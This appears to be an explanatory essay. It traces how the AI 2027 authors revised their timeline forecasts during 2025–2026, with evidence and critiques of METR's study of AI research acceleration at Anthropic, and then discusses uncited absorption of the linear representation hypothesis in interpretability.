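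### AI 2027 and its dates

Many readers took the title of *AI 2027* as its authors' central estimate. In November 2025 the AI Futures Project added a note saying that 2027 had been the most likely year, but their medians were somewhat later. In a made-up example, the chances are 5% for 2026, 15% for 2027, 12% for 2028, 10% for 2029 and 8% for 2030, with the rest spread over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is the end of 2030, when the cumulative chance reaches 50%.

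The forecasts then moved in both directions:

| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| April to November 2025 | Eli Lifland's median for AI that matches top experts went from 2031 to 2035 | Later |
| April 2026 | Daniel Kokotajlo's median for automated coding went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030 | Earlier |
| August 2026 | Small changes after the authors improved their methods | Slightly earlier |
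| November 2026 | All the forecasters expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | Much earlier |

"Automated coding" here means that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AIs. A superhuman AI researcher is the equivalent for the whole research staff. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that news articles about the earlier changes to their forecasts contained substantial errors.

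In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) assessed their own scenario and found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the predicted speed, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. The scenario predicted that the best score on a standard programming test would reach 85% by mid-2025, but it was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave faster progress in coding as the main reason for moving the predicted dates earlier.

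The November revision followed an 11-week study of Anthropic by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that AI's contribution was five months ahead of the scenario. In August, even the group's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a large speedup by November below 4%.

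The evidence for this revision has gaps. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that the study is about automating AI research and has no bearing on whether such AI would soon surpass experts in everything else. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance of that broader milestone before 2028.

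*AI 2027* was wrong about some details of 2025, but as of December 2026 it is still too early to judge its central date. William Thomson's estimate of the age of the Earth also rested on a model that left out something important, but physicists took decades to find the mistake.

Only anecdotal evidence exists on whether the scenario lost readers because of the revisions. In *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, Kaveh (2026) rejects the scenario's ending because moving enough material to build a machine civilisation would take too long, but still calls the scenario "a foundational text".

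### Ideas that no longer need a source

The sociologist Robert Merton called it "obliteration by incorporation" when an idea becomes so familiar that people stop citing its source. In interpretability, this may be happening to the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network represents each concept as a direction. *Toy Models of Superposition* relied on this idea, but the idea is older. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues showed that if you take a language model's numbers for "king", subtract those for "man" and add those for "woman", the result is close to the numbers for "queen".

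*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) introduces the hypothesis with "one good citation", a 2023 paper by Turner and others. Hewitt says that such ideas have become part of the field's intuition as well as hypotheses to test. Hewitt takes a precise version from a 2024 note by Olah, which claims that a network combines concepts by adding their directions and that a longer vector means a concept is more strongly present.

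Hewitt found exceptions to both. One vector, added to a model's activity at four different lengths, steered the model towards four different tasks. Two vectors that each worked for one task steered it towards an unrelated task when added together. Hewitt trained these vectors to behave this way, so the results show that exceptions exist but not how common they are. Hewitt also notes that adding vectors often works well in practice, which defenders of the hypothesis can cite.

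Losing citations in this way can be a sign that an explanation succeeded. But readers who pick up an idea secondhand may not learn the conditions under which it holds, as happened when physicists applied Feynman diagrams to nuclear forces.

Hewitt's choice of citation is only one example. An idea could also be absorbed, so that most papers use it without citing its source, even while citations to that source rise. If 80 of the 100 papers that use an idea cite its source, and later 200 of 1,000 do, citations have more than doubled while the share has fallen from 80% to 20%. Measuring absorption would require finding the papers that use the idea without naming anyone, as Kaiser did for Feynman diagrams.
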